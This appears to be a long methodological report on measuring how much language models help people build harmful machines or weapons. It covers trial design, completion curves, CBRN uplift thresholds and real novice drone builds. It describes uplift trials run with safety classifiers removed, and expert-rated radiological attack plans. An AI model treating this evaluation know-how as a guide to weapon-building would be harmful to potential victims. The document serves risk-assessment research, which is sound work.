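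The researchers then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned at the outset. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that the models of mid-2025 helped these novices modestly, though they may not have helped at all and are unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

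None of these figures should go into an estimate for the drone or the robot. Much laboratory work depends on hand skills, and a language model can't handle cells for a beginner, though it can write a beginner's tracking software. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks separate, so the trial did not test whether participants could join them into one complete workflow.

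Even within biology, results vary widely with the kind of test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a computer-based trial with 57 novices in which models made answers about four times as accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing such results directly with those from real laboratories, and recommends reporting uplift separately by level of expertise. For the drone, Hong and colleagues' trial is most useful as an example of careful design.

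### How many people to recruit

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than pilot tests and consulted experts had suggested, so the researchers ended up with too little data.

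The researchers running the robot trial would do a similar calculation. Suppose they expect 20% of the kit group and 40% of the model group to succeed. They test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

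where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.4 and p̄ = 0.3, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04, so n is just over 81. Rounding up gives 82 people per group, or 246 for three groups. In Hong and colleagues' trial about one person in six dropped out or missed too many sessions, so it would be sensible to recruit nearly 100 per group.

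Smaller differences require far more people to detect. In the earlier invented example of the drone in the park, 30% succeeded with older tools and 40% with the new model, and detecting that difference would take 356 people per group. A doubling of the success rate is also harder to detect when the rate starts low. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 435 people per group, more than a rise from 20% to 40% does.

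Comparing the model with web search alone is much cheaper. If 5% of people succeed with web search and 40% succeed with the model, 22 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A researcher with a small budget therefore has a good reason to leave out the older tools, even though this inflates the model's apparent contribution.

Experts disagree about how much statistical certainty to aim for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. The robot trial would then need 139 people per group instead of 82. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests, and that researchers should concentrate instead on describing how a model changes what people do.

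A pilot with ten people is probably better used for description, since it can locate the bottleneck and expose a badly designed task. But somebody deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how many more people would succeed with it, which only a large trial can estimate. A trial that can't meet the stricter threshold may miss a real increase in danger, and that error may be worse than a false alarm.

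### Problems that can distort the result

Keeping language models out of the comparison groups is getting harder because search engines now include AI-written answers in their results and most people have easy access to a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked known AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. They let participants read online forums but not post on them, and prohibited study at home. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI, though excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

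Leaks like this make a model look less useful than it is. If a quarter of the robot trial's kit group secretly used a model and benefited fully, that group's success rate would rise from 20% to 25%. The measured difference would fall from 20 points to 15, and the researchers would need 152 people per group instead of 82 to detect it.

Measuring what language models add to older tools still requires testing some people without a model, even though this has become artificial now that a web without AI no longer exists.

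Weak incentives are another problem. A volunteer whose target is a stuffed bear will give up much sooner than an obsessed stalker would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones, but warn that bonuses also tempt people to break the rules. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol.

Motivation may also differ between groups, because participants know whether they have a model. In Project Fetch, morale was steadier in the team with Claude. If people in the kit group give up early because the work is miserable, their lost effort will increase the model's measured benefit, even though a determined stalker might have continued without it. Researchers can at least record how long each person works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results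 of 20 scientific papers, partly with AI agents. The researchers kept and published detailed session logs because participants inevitably knew whether they had AI help.

A model's refusals can hide what it can do. If it refuses to help with a task that resembles stalking, the trial may find little uplift, but the result could change once the developer loosens the safeguards or releases the model's weights. Hong and colleagues therefore used models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a three-group trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, using both the standard version of Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. The trial found no significant uplift.

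The stuffed bear creates the opposite problem, because a request for help with a toy should not trigger a refusal. The trial therefore measures what the model can do rather than what a stalker would get from it. Researchers could separately check how often the released model refuses the harmful version of the request and report both results.

Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during Hong and colleagues' eight weeks, so some participants finished with better tools than they started with. Project Fetch's results went out of date even faster. Ilie and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the quicker human team.

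Nobody can run a trial with hundreds of people for every release. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials to find the steps where models help, then turning those steps into automated tests that researchers can repeat on each new model. For the robot, researchers might test whether a new model can connect the software to the motors, the step where most of the kit group failed. Such a test would help warn researchers when the human results need updating, but it would not replace them.

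### What researchers should report

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmark tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. An appendix, based on interviews with people who have run human trials, gives preliminary guidance on reporting such trials. McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to explain how they chose the task, whom they recruited and how they define terms such as "novice". A report should also give the size of effect the trial could detect, the steps taken to prevent cheating and leaks, the participants' training in AI, and whether the models had their safeguards on.

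Under the STREAM standard, developers reporting benchmark tests should state which results would have changed their conclusions and whether they recorded this in advance. This information would be just as valuable for a trial with people. Developers should also report what resources people in a human comparison group could use. For the robot trial, that report should list everything in the kit, with dates.

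*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating the result in one sentence. With 82 people per group and the success rates assumed above, that sentence might read: "Among adults who had never programmed, access to this model for a month raised the share whose robot followed the bear by 20 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 34), compared with web search and the listed older tools." The interval is wide even for a trial of this size, and applying the result to engineers, a newer model or a drone outdoors would take further evidence.

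## Telling a lower skill barrier from saved time

The trial with the robot and the stuffed bear lasts a month, so it is unclear what 20 extra successes per 100 people would mean. If those 20 people could never have got the robot to follow the bear without the model, then the model has let new people build this kind of machine. If they just needed another six weeks, the model has only saved them time, though that may still raise the number of attempts.

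### The ample-time test

To distinguish a lower skill barrier from saved time, researchers have to give people more time than they are likely to need. The model has lowered the skill barrier if people succeed with it who would have failed without it, even with ample time. If the same people succeed either way but finish sooner with the model, it has only saved them time.

Exam designers make a similar distinction. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* (2022) explains that a power test gives everyone enough time and scores the correctness of their answers, while a speed test has too many easy questions for most people to finish and counts how many they complete. Many real exams combine the two, as does a one-month trial of drone building.

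Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, quote the psychologist Thurstone, who defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of doing a task "in infinite time". They also point out that people's ranking in an exam can change with the pace it demands, because some lose more accuracy than others when they hurry. The ranking of tools could also change with the time allowed, so a language model might look far better than a kit of older tools after a month but no better after a year.

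"Ample" time should mean longer than a real wrongdoer would plausibly keep trying. A year seems generous for someone who wants to stalk a neighbour. Unlimited time would be the wrong standard even if a trial could run that long, because many novices could eventually take a degree in robotics. If participants fail in a year-long trial, researchers should report that they failed within a year, not that they could never have succeeded.

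### Completion curves

A completion curve plots the share of a group that has finished against the time since the start. Once the curve levels off, probably everyone who is going to finish has done so, but if it is still climbing on the last day, the trial stopped too early.

In an invented one-month trial, 10 of 100 novices succeed with older tools and 40 of 100 with the model. The table shows two ways the results could develop if the trial continued for a year.

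| Time since the start | Barrier fell: older tools | Barrier fell: model | Time saved: older tools | Time saved: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 months | 13 | 44 | 24 | 42 |
| 6 months | 15 | 45 | 35 | 42 |
| 12 months | 15 | 45 | 40 | 42 |

Suppose that after one month there are 10 successes with older tools and 40 with the model. If the totals after a year are 15 and 45, the model lowered the skill barrier, because 11 more months hardly helped the people with older tools. If the totals are 40 and 42, the model mostly saved time. The one-month results alone don't show which happened.

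A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of people who would ever finish, and let G(t) be the share of those people who have finished by time t. The height of the completion curve is then

F(t) = p × G(t)

A lower skill barrier raises *p*, the share of people who will ever finish, while convenience raises only G(t), the share of those people who have finished by time t. The trial measures the product of the two. If 10% of people using older tools finish within a month, it could be that 15% will ever finish and two thirds of them already have (0.15 × 0.67), or that 40% will ever finish and a quarter of them already have (0.40 × 0.25).

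If we assume that the model never causes anyone to fail, we can also use the year-long figures to roughly split the 30 extra successes at one month into people who would have succeeded later with older tools and people who would not. In the case where the barrier fell, only five more people would have succeeded with older tools between the first month and the twelfth, so at least 25 of the 30 would still have failed after a year without the model. In the case where the model saved time, it added only two successes over the year, so at least 28 of the 30 would have succeeded within the year using older tools.

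Real results will often fall somewhere in between, such as 25 against 45. The curves could even cross, because people who rely on a model from the first day may learn less than people who struggle with tutorials, and the second group might be ahead after a year.

### Knowing when to stop

Medical statisticians face a similar problem with cancer treatments, which may cure more patients or only delay relapse in those they don't cure. Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, use a model that estimates the two effects separately. It requires following patients until nearly everyone who will relapse has done so. For osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, doctors have a good idea of how long that takes, because more than 95% of patients who go five years without a relapse are considered cured. For novices building drones,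 nobody has a similarly good idea of how long it takes until nearly everyone who will succeed has done so.

Stopping when the curve looks flat can give a badly wrong result, as Putter and Andersen (2026) show in *No cure for cure models*. They simulated 5,000 patients and ended the follow-up after two to three units of time. The curves had levelled off, and slightly more than half of the patients appeared to be permanently safe. Standard statistical tests indicated that the plateau was real and the follow-up was long enough. When they extended the follow-up to between six and seven units, the apparently safe share fell to about a quarter. In fact nobody was safe. Some patients only appeared to be because the risk in the simulation came in waves and both follow-ups had ended in a lull.

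Putter and Andersen admit that their curve looks contrived, but progress in building things may well also come in waves. In the first phase of Project Fetch, one person got a sensor connected only near the end of the day. A group of novices could be stuck on the same connection for weeks, and their curve would stay flat until several of them solved it.

People who give up also complicate the analysis. Treating their outcomes as simply unknown assumes that they would have gone on to succeed as often as those who stayed, which is probably too optimistic. Counting them as failures is too pessimistic if the real wrongdoer is more persistent than a paid volunteer. Researchers should therefore plot the share who have given up alongside the share who have finished. Putter and Andersen recommend much the same for patients who die of something else before they can relapse.

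A year-long trial would need only 36 people per group to detect a difference between 15% and 45%, by the sample-size formula used for the robot trial. If the true rates were 40% and 42%, the interval for the difference would run from roughly −21 to +25 percentage points. The size of the effect would remain very uncertain, but the trial would just exclude a difference of 30 points. The hard part would be keeping volunteers for a year. One compromise is to run the large trial for a month and then pay a random sample of the people who haven't finished to continue.

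### Real curves from the biology trial

Hong and colleagues plotted completion curves for their eight-week laboratory trial. The group with models needed fewer attempts to grow cells and finished about six days sooner. That lead could reflect extra successes as well as saved time, because the researchers calculated it from the area between the two curves, which treats anyone who never succeeded as still working on the last day. If 14% of people succeeded four weeks before the end instead of never, that alone would produce a lead of nearly four days.

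The actual gap in final success was about that size but could have been due to chance, so the models may have lowered the barrier to growing cells, saved time, or done both. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials might need to run longer.

Their DNA task is a clearer example of speed without added skill. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people with only the internet, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents.

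The trial also shows why researchers need to choose carefully how they measure time. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, and some tasks opened weeks after the start, so the days counted for one task included work on others. In the robot trial, everyone should start the same single task at the same time, and researchers should log hours of work as well as days.

### A professor's control station

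Most evidence about language models and home-made machines comes from individual builders' accounts, which include no curves. Applying the ample-time test to these accounts is still useful because it shows what information each one lacks.

Peter Burke, the engineering professor who had AI write all the code for a drone control station, has the best figures on time saved. A pilot uses a control station to watch a drone on a map and order it to take off, fly to a point or land. Burke puts the work at about 100 hours, or two to two and a half weeks. He estimates that successive groups of students had spent 2,000 hours, about 20 times as long, developing a very similar station over the previous four years.

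The comparison overstates how much time the AI saved, though probably not by enough to erase the saving. Burke worked out the 2,000 hours from course credits, counting ten students at nine hours a week for two ten-week terms, and added a week or two of his own time. The students spent some of those hours learning. Their station also had a login system and a database for fleets of drones, which the new one lacked. By the time Burke started again, he had years of experience with such projects and knew what he wanted.

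This is convenience by the ample-time test, because Burke's group had already built such a station without a language model, so there was no barrier for the model to remove. He spent more than half of the first 16 hours waiting for the model to reply, so a faster model would have saved him more time.

Burke fixed errors by copying the error messages into the chat and asking the model to fix the cause, rather than searching the code line by line. A beginner could do this too, which hints at a lower skill barrier. But Burke also recognised when the files had grown too large for the model to handle, and could judge that its overall design was sound. On test flights, he kept a manual controller ready and flew over an empty field. One version failed to take off on command. A novice might have got stuck at any of these points, and Burke's account can't show how often that would happen.

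### A reporter's drone

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter without engineering training, started with much less expertise. He spent months trying to build an autonomous attack drone with the help of chatbots, with chalk as its payload in place of a weapon. His account appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in August 2026. He got the vision software to identify and track a type of moving target in a single day.

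The aircraft took months. Smith learned to solder and to assemble the frame, but found that wiring diagrams were wrong or didn't exist. He hired a young man who knew circuits, consulted drone experts in Africa and South Asia, and then hired a local expert to interpret one of those experts' advice. At the end of early flights, the drone tipped over and ground down its propellers. Eventually he could fly it by hand and land it softly.

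On its first autonomous flight in late July, the drone followed its planned route and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but it came down too fast and was smashed. The flight software followed the map coordinates correctly but mishandled altitude. The account describes no flight in which the drone tracked anything, so the vision software and the aircraft never worked together in the air.

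The day of programming is the most worrying part because it suggests that someone with "rudimentary cyber skills", as Smith puts it, can now complete a step that used to need a programmer. But nobody knows how he would have done with an ordinary object detector and a good tutorial. Under the ample-time test, the model lowered the skill barrier if he would still have failed after a year, but only saved him time if he would have succeeded after three weeks.

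The model produced no success for the whole machine, but the progress on vision still matters. If the aircraft is the bottleneck, a lower barrier in the software will have little effect on the completion curve until the aircraft becomes easier to build or buy. The curve could then rise quickly. Researchers should therefore draw a curve for each step as well as for the finished machine.

### A cadet's application

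Joshua Lynch, a US Air Force cadet who had never programmed, spent three months trying to make a battlefield application by describing what he wanted to chatbots. His mentor, Laura Niss of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, observed how his opinion of the chatbots changed. According to MIT's *How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* (2026), Lynch hoped to include AI-assisted target recognition, surveillance, autonomous strikes and communications. He ended up with a program that analyses maps and drafts planning documents by passing them to a chatbot.

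He spent most of the project learning to recognise and work around the chatbots' limits. The chatbots often changed parts of the code unrelated to his request. He also failed to notice that the finished program was sending its documents to a Gemini model elsewhere instead of reading them on his computer, a serious fault in software meant for military plans.

Lynch got a working prototype without writing code himself, which is more than many beginners manage. MIT concludes that chatbots can enable service members without technical training to produce "viable" applications. One cadet with a technical mentor is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the prototype wasn't secure enough for its intended use. Lynch and Niss (2026) are more modest in *From Hype to Reality*, calling the project a case study and reporting significant gaps between the AI industry's demonstrations and operational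 reality.

The project also shows that whether someone has "finished" depends on how the goal is defined. After three months, Lynch had failed to meet his original goal but had met a revised one. If everyone in a trial could revise the goal this way, nearly all of them would finish and the curve would be meaningless. Someone other than the builder also has to check the result, because a beginner may not know that it is faulty.

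### What the three builds lack

| Builder | Skill at the start | Time | Result | Main gaps in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke | Expert who had built a similar station | About 100 hours | Working control station | No control group; no novices; estimated hours |
| Smith | Reporter without engineering training | Months; one day for the vision software | Crashed drone | No control group; paid help; no test of tracking in flight |
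| Lynch | No programming | Three months | Prototype for processing documents | No control group; technical mentor; changed goal |

The most important omission is a control group. Burke's would be similar engineers with equal experience who built the same station without a language model. Smith's would be reporters with the same budget and hired help, but only older tools and tutorials. Lynch's would be cadets who spent three months on a programming course with the same mentor. Without such groups, nobody can draw the lower curve, whose height determines whether a success counts as a lower barrier or as saved time.

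Surveying many builders doesn't solve the problem either. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before, but 45% described familiar work that they now did faster. Another 24.2% described work for which they had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity. That figure doesn't separate missing skill or knowledge from missing labor, because a lack of capacity includes jobs that would only have needed a second engineer.

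These are the developers' own impressions, and only about 9% of those invited replied. Self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect. Choudhuri and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up.

In the survey, a further 12.7% described work that they could have done before but had never started. One developer used AI to automate a tedious job in an hour and thought it would have taken about 30 hours without it, too long to be worth the trouble. The ample-time test classes such cases as convenience, even though the work would not have happened without AI. A trial that pays everyone to start the work can't detect this effect.

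### When the model does nearly all the work

In June 2026 Anthropic reported a second phase of Project Fetch, its experiment with robot dogs. Instead of teams, this phase used a researcher who plugged a laptop into the robot, entered an initial prompt, approved the commands that Claude Opus 4.7 wanted to run, and told the model when to start the next task.

| | Team without Claude, August 2025 | Team with Claude, August 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
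|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four and one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The times for Opus 4.7 are averages of three runs, which differed little. The model quickly found the best way to connect to the robot's sensors and made the connection within minutes. This step had taken the team without Claude its whole morning. Less than a year earlier, before the first phase, Anthropic had tested whether the older Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it had failed to get past this step.

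Opus 4.7 still made mistakes, such as choosing an outdated program for detecting the ball. It worked around the problem but probably lost time in one of the runs as a result. It also failed to fetch the ball, because it could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. Both human teams had failed to program this too. A researcher with more robotics experience later showed that the task was possible, and Anthropic thinks it very likely that current models could do it with more time and supporting software. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested on drone software.

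Claude was a convenience for Anthropic's engineers on the four shared tasks, because the team without it completed them, although with a hint. That team didn't complete the fifth task, but a single day is too short to tell whether its members lacked the skill or only the time. Neither kind of help led to a successful fetch, so the skill barrier remained for everyone except the more experienced researcher.

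For a complete novice, the same results could mean a lower skill barrier. If a person only has to plug in a cable, describe the goal and approve commands, the knowledge that the four tasks used to require may no longer matter. People with the model would then finish at about the same time, whatever their background, and their completion curve would rise almost vertically. But no novice took part, and the Anthropic researcher who wrote the prompt had a list of sensible steps from the year before. A fair test would let beginners start with only the robot and the goal.

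### Does the user's skill still matter?

The largest body of evidence on this comes from ordinary work with a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

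Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A background in programming mattered much less than understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

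These figures are observational. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than Claude correcting the user, which might be more common in sessions that go well. The data also lack a comparison group working without the model. The results therefore describe who gets the most from a coding agent, but not how many people it has enabled to do something new.

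A session is also much shorter than a project. If each session were an independent attempt at the same task, a novice with a 15% chance of success per session would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 sessions. Someone with a 30% chance per session would have a more than 99% chance. The novice's disadvantage would then mostly be needing more time. But a novice who misunderstands the problem may fail in the same way 20 times. Telling which case is closer to the truth would require a completion curve for whole projects.

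Evidence from biology suggests that users can even make a model perform worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer-based trial in which models made 57 novices about four times as accurate. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

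Thirteen hours is a long time to spend on a problem but far too short to learn virology, so the gap is more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge than a lack of time, at least for people who wouldn't study for months. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have. If so, an agent that needs less direction could help beginners more than a chatbot does, even without any additional knowledge.

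The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Answering an exam question or connecting to a known robot is a well-defined task, and a user can add little once the model is good enough. Skill matters more when somebody has to decide what to build and notice mistakes. Lynch overlooked where his documents were going, and an experienced drone pilot would probably have checked how Smith's drone handled altitude before letting it fly autonomously. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that AI can supply skills faster than it can reliably judge its own work. Better models may narrow this gap, since Fable 5 already checked some of its own drone software in simulation.

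### The skills that remain in the hands

Models have changed software writing more than any other part of these projects. Smith still had to solder, wire and balance an aircraft, and the chatbots didn't identify the problem when he put one of a dozen wires in the wrong place. Photographs might help with such a fault, but 40% of the model users in the biology trial never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach physical techniques better than text, which would explain their participants' preference for YouTube.

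Steering a robot by hand can also remain useful after a model has written everything else. In the first phase of Project Fetch, people with some practice could use a controller to make the robot nudge the ball back to the start. They watched the ball drift, corrected the robot and learned from their mistakes. Opus 4.7 didn't match them when it had to write a program for the same job.

A would-be stalker can pay for many of these physical skills instead of learning them. Smith hired people, but a stalker who did the same would risk being reported. Smith built his drone from parts because he wanted one he could program freely. For someone who starts with a finished drone, a day's progress on the software could matter much more than it did for Smith.

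## Turning a measured difference into an estimate of added harm

A trial with a robot and a stuffed bear can show how many more people succeed when they use a model. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how many more people will get hurt. That number also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how many of them try, and what happens once they have a working machine.

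### From success rates to injuries

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

harmful events a year = people with intent × share who try each year × share of those who get a working system × share of working systems that cause injury

The marginal risk is this product calculated with the baseline tools and the model together, minus the product calculated with the baseline tools alone. A trial supplies only the share of people who get a working system, and only for the baseline that its comparison group used.

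Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to hurt someone with a machine that finds its target on its own. Building one is hard. With older tools, 2% of these people try in a given year, 10% of those who try get a working system, and 20% of the working systems injure someone. That makes 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4 events a year, or one every two and a half years. With the model, 3% try and 25% of those get a working system. If 20% of the working systems still injure someone, that makes 1.5 events a year.

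Now suppose the machine only has to follow a person its operator has selected. Older tools suffice for this, so 80% of those who try already succeed, and the model raises the figure to 88%. The estimate of added harm depends on whether the model's convenience also leads more people to try.

| Task and tools | Share who try | Share who succeed | Events a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
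| Hard task, older tools | 2% | 10% | 0.4 | |
| Hard task, with the model | 3% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Easy task, older tools | 2% | 80% | 3.2 | |
| Easy task, with the model, same attempts | 2% | 88% | 3.52 | 0.32 |
| Easy task, with the model, more attempts | 3% | 88% | 5.28 | 2.08 |

Convenience can matter most for tasks that people could already do with older tools. If attempts rise on both tasks, the model adds nearly twice as many events on the easy task as on the hard one. A trial would make the hard task look about twice as worrying, because it would find a gain of 15 percentage points there and 8 on the easy task. But most people who try the easy task succeed, so even with older tools, ten more attempts a year add 1.6 events, compared with only 0.2 for the hard task.

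Researchers rarely measure this effect on attempts. The closest evidence is probably the Microsoft survey, in which some developers had used AI for work they could have done before but had never started. A researcher could get better evidence by giving a random half of a hobby club free access to a model, without suggesting a project, and counting how many people in each half start building a robot that follows its owner. The result would be better than a guess, although hobbyists may not respond to convenience as stalkers do.

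The assumed rise from 2% to 3% could easily be too large. Someone obsessed with a neighbour might not be deterred by having to spend a few evenings on tutorials. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also offers some evidence against a large effect. In its estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, the number of attempts per attacker was never the factor that changed the risk most. But these estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts, and the models reasoned that frequent attacks raise the chance of getting caught. The number of attackers, which is closer to the share of people who try, was a separate factor. With AI, the estimated number of attackers rose for ransomware against small companies but hardly changed for ransomware against large ones.

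The cyber researchers calculated each factor's share of the increase by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. By the same method, the rise in attempts accounts for 31% of the increase on the hard task (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.75) and 81% on the easy one (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.65).

### Severity, defences and bottlenecks

Events in this formula can range from a bruise to a massacre. To include severity, the analyst multiplies each product by the average harm per event, which may be higher with the model. But an average can hide rare disasters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that its approach probably underestimates total risk where a few events cause most of the harm, and recommends modelling those events separately.

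Defences reduce the expected harm at several stages. Fear of arrest lowers the share of people who try, a model's refusals lower the share who succeed, and bystanders who hear a drone and go indoors lower the share of working systems that cause injury. The analyst has to count each effect only once, or the estimate of risk will be too low.

The share of people who succeed at a task is the product of the success rates at each step, so the steps a model doesn't help with limit how much it can raise the total. The 10% on the hard task might come from 50% of people getting a machine that moves reliably, 40% of those getting the search software to work, and 50% of those joining the two. A model that made the software step certain would raise the total from 10% to 25%. It would have to help with the other steps to raise the total further, however good its programming became.

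Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same reasoning to biological weapons and warn against overlooking alternative ways to complete a step. If 20% of people could build a suitable machine and 45% could adapt a finished product, and the two chances are independent, then 56% could do at least one (1 − 0.8 × 0.55). An analyst who considered only building would estimate 20% and badly underestimate the risk.

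### Asking experts for the missing numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the research group SaferAI published in December 2025, sets out a way to fill in such a formula when data are scarce. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a success. They proceed in six stages:

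1. Choose a few representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk without language models.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

The baseline comes largely from base rates (how often something has happened in the past), and a specialist reviews each scenario. To estimate the model's effect, the researchers ask experts to imagine a language model that is barely able to complete a particular benchmark task, and to judge how likely an attacker using it would be to complete a particular step. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.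 A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total each time, producing a spread of possible totals.

The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They took a scenario with twelve probabilities, falsified three of them and wrote false reasons to match. They told the reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, that some values might be false, but didn't say which. For one step, they had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. For another, they had raised it from 70% to 90%, and he thought it a little high. For the third, they had cut it from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he didn't expect this step to be much of an obstacle.

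The researchers concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. That conclusion is generous, because the test involved only one reviewer, who was forewarned, and errors of 20 to 65 percentage points. The test suggests that an expert can catch a large mistake, but the original estimates could still be wrong. In their notes on all three estimates, the researchers describe the source material as weak.

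In the cyber work, the researchers did not ask experts about AI's effect on any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. This saves effort and loses little, since such a step has little room to improve. However, the method does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although the researchers acknowledge that a higher chance could attract more of them. Where older tools already suffice, much of the added harm may come from these extra attackers, so an analyst would have to estimate their number with particular care.

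Experts struggle to agree on this kind of number. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one ransomware scenario, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. The human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

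### How large a difference has to be

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* sets a numerical threshold for "material" uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published it in July 2026. In the accompanying study, 527 people with little relevant training wrote attack plans. One group used an unreleased model, another used only public tools such as a search engine, and a third planned without the model on one day and revised its plans with it on another. Experts then rated the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

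The researchers count a difference as material if it is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple comparisons and covers at least 10% of the rating scale, which means 10 percentage points for a probability. Both conditions must hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model against the weaknesses, updated its content filters and tested again, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

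Requiring a minimum size is sensible, because a large enough trial can make a trivial difference statistically significant. But a fixed margin works poorly where older tools suffice. If it were applied to the success rates in the invented example, the hard task's 15-point difference would count and the easy task's 8-point difference would not, even though the easy task may add more events. It would also exclude a ninefold rise from 1% to 9%. Requiring a gain on both kinds of plan is also strict, since in at least one field the two kinds showed significant changes in opposite directions.

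Another criterion in the framework compares the experts' ratings with the history of real plots. Of 387 chemical weapons plots, 214 (55%) led to the use of an agent, compared with 23 of 89 biological plots (26%) and 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%). Eleven of the chemical plots (3%) caused at least 100 casualties, while none of the biological or radiological plots did.

The experts gave the radiological plans written or revised with the model an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties. Nobody carried out a plan, so the experts could only imagine what would go wrong. It seems likelier that they overrated the plans than that the model had made beginners far more dangerous than any past radiological plotter. This criterion also uses only the plans made with the model, so a high rating cannot by itself show that the model caused the danger. Using 21% in the formula as a real success rate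 would probably overstate the risk greatly.

### What past drone attacks can and cannot supply

For armed drones, an estimate of added harm can start from a record of real attacks. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) identified 1,122 drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. The drones reached their targets in 50.8% of the attacks, defenders stopped them in 37.3%, and the outcome of the rest is unknown. The attacks killed 494 people and injured 868. Attacks for which casualties are known averaged 0.79 deaths and 1.4 injuries.

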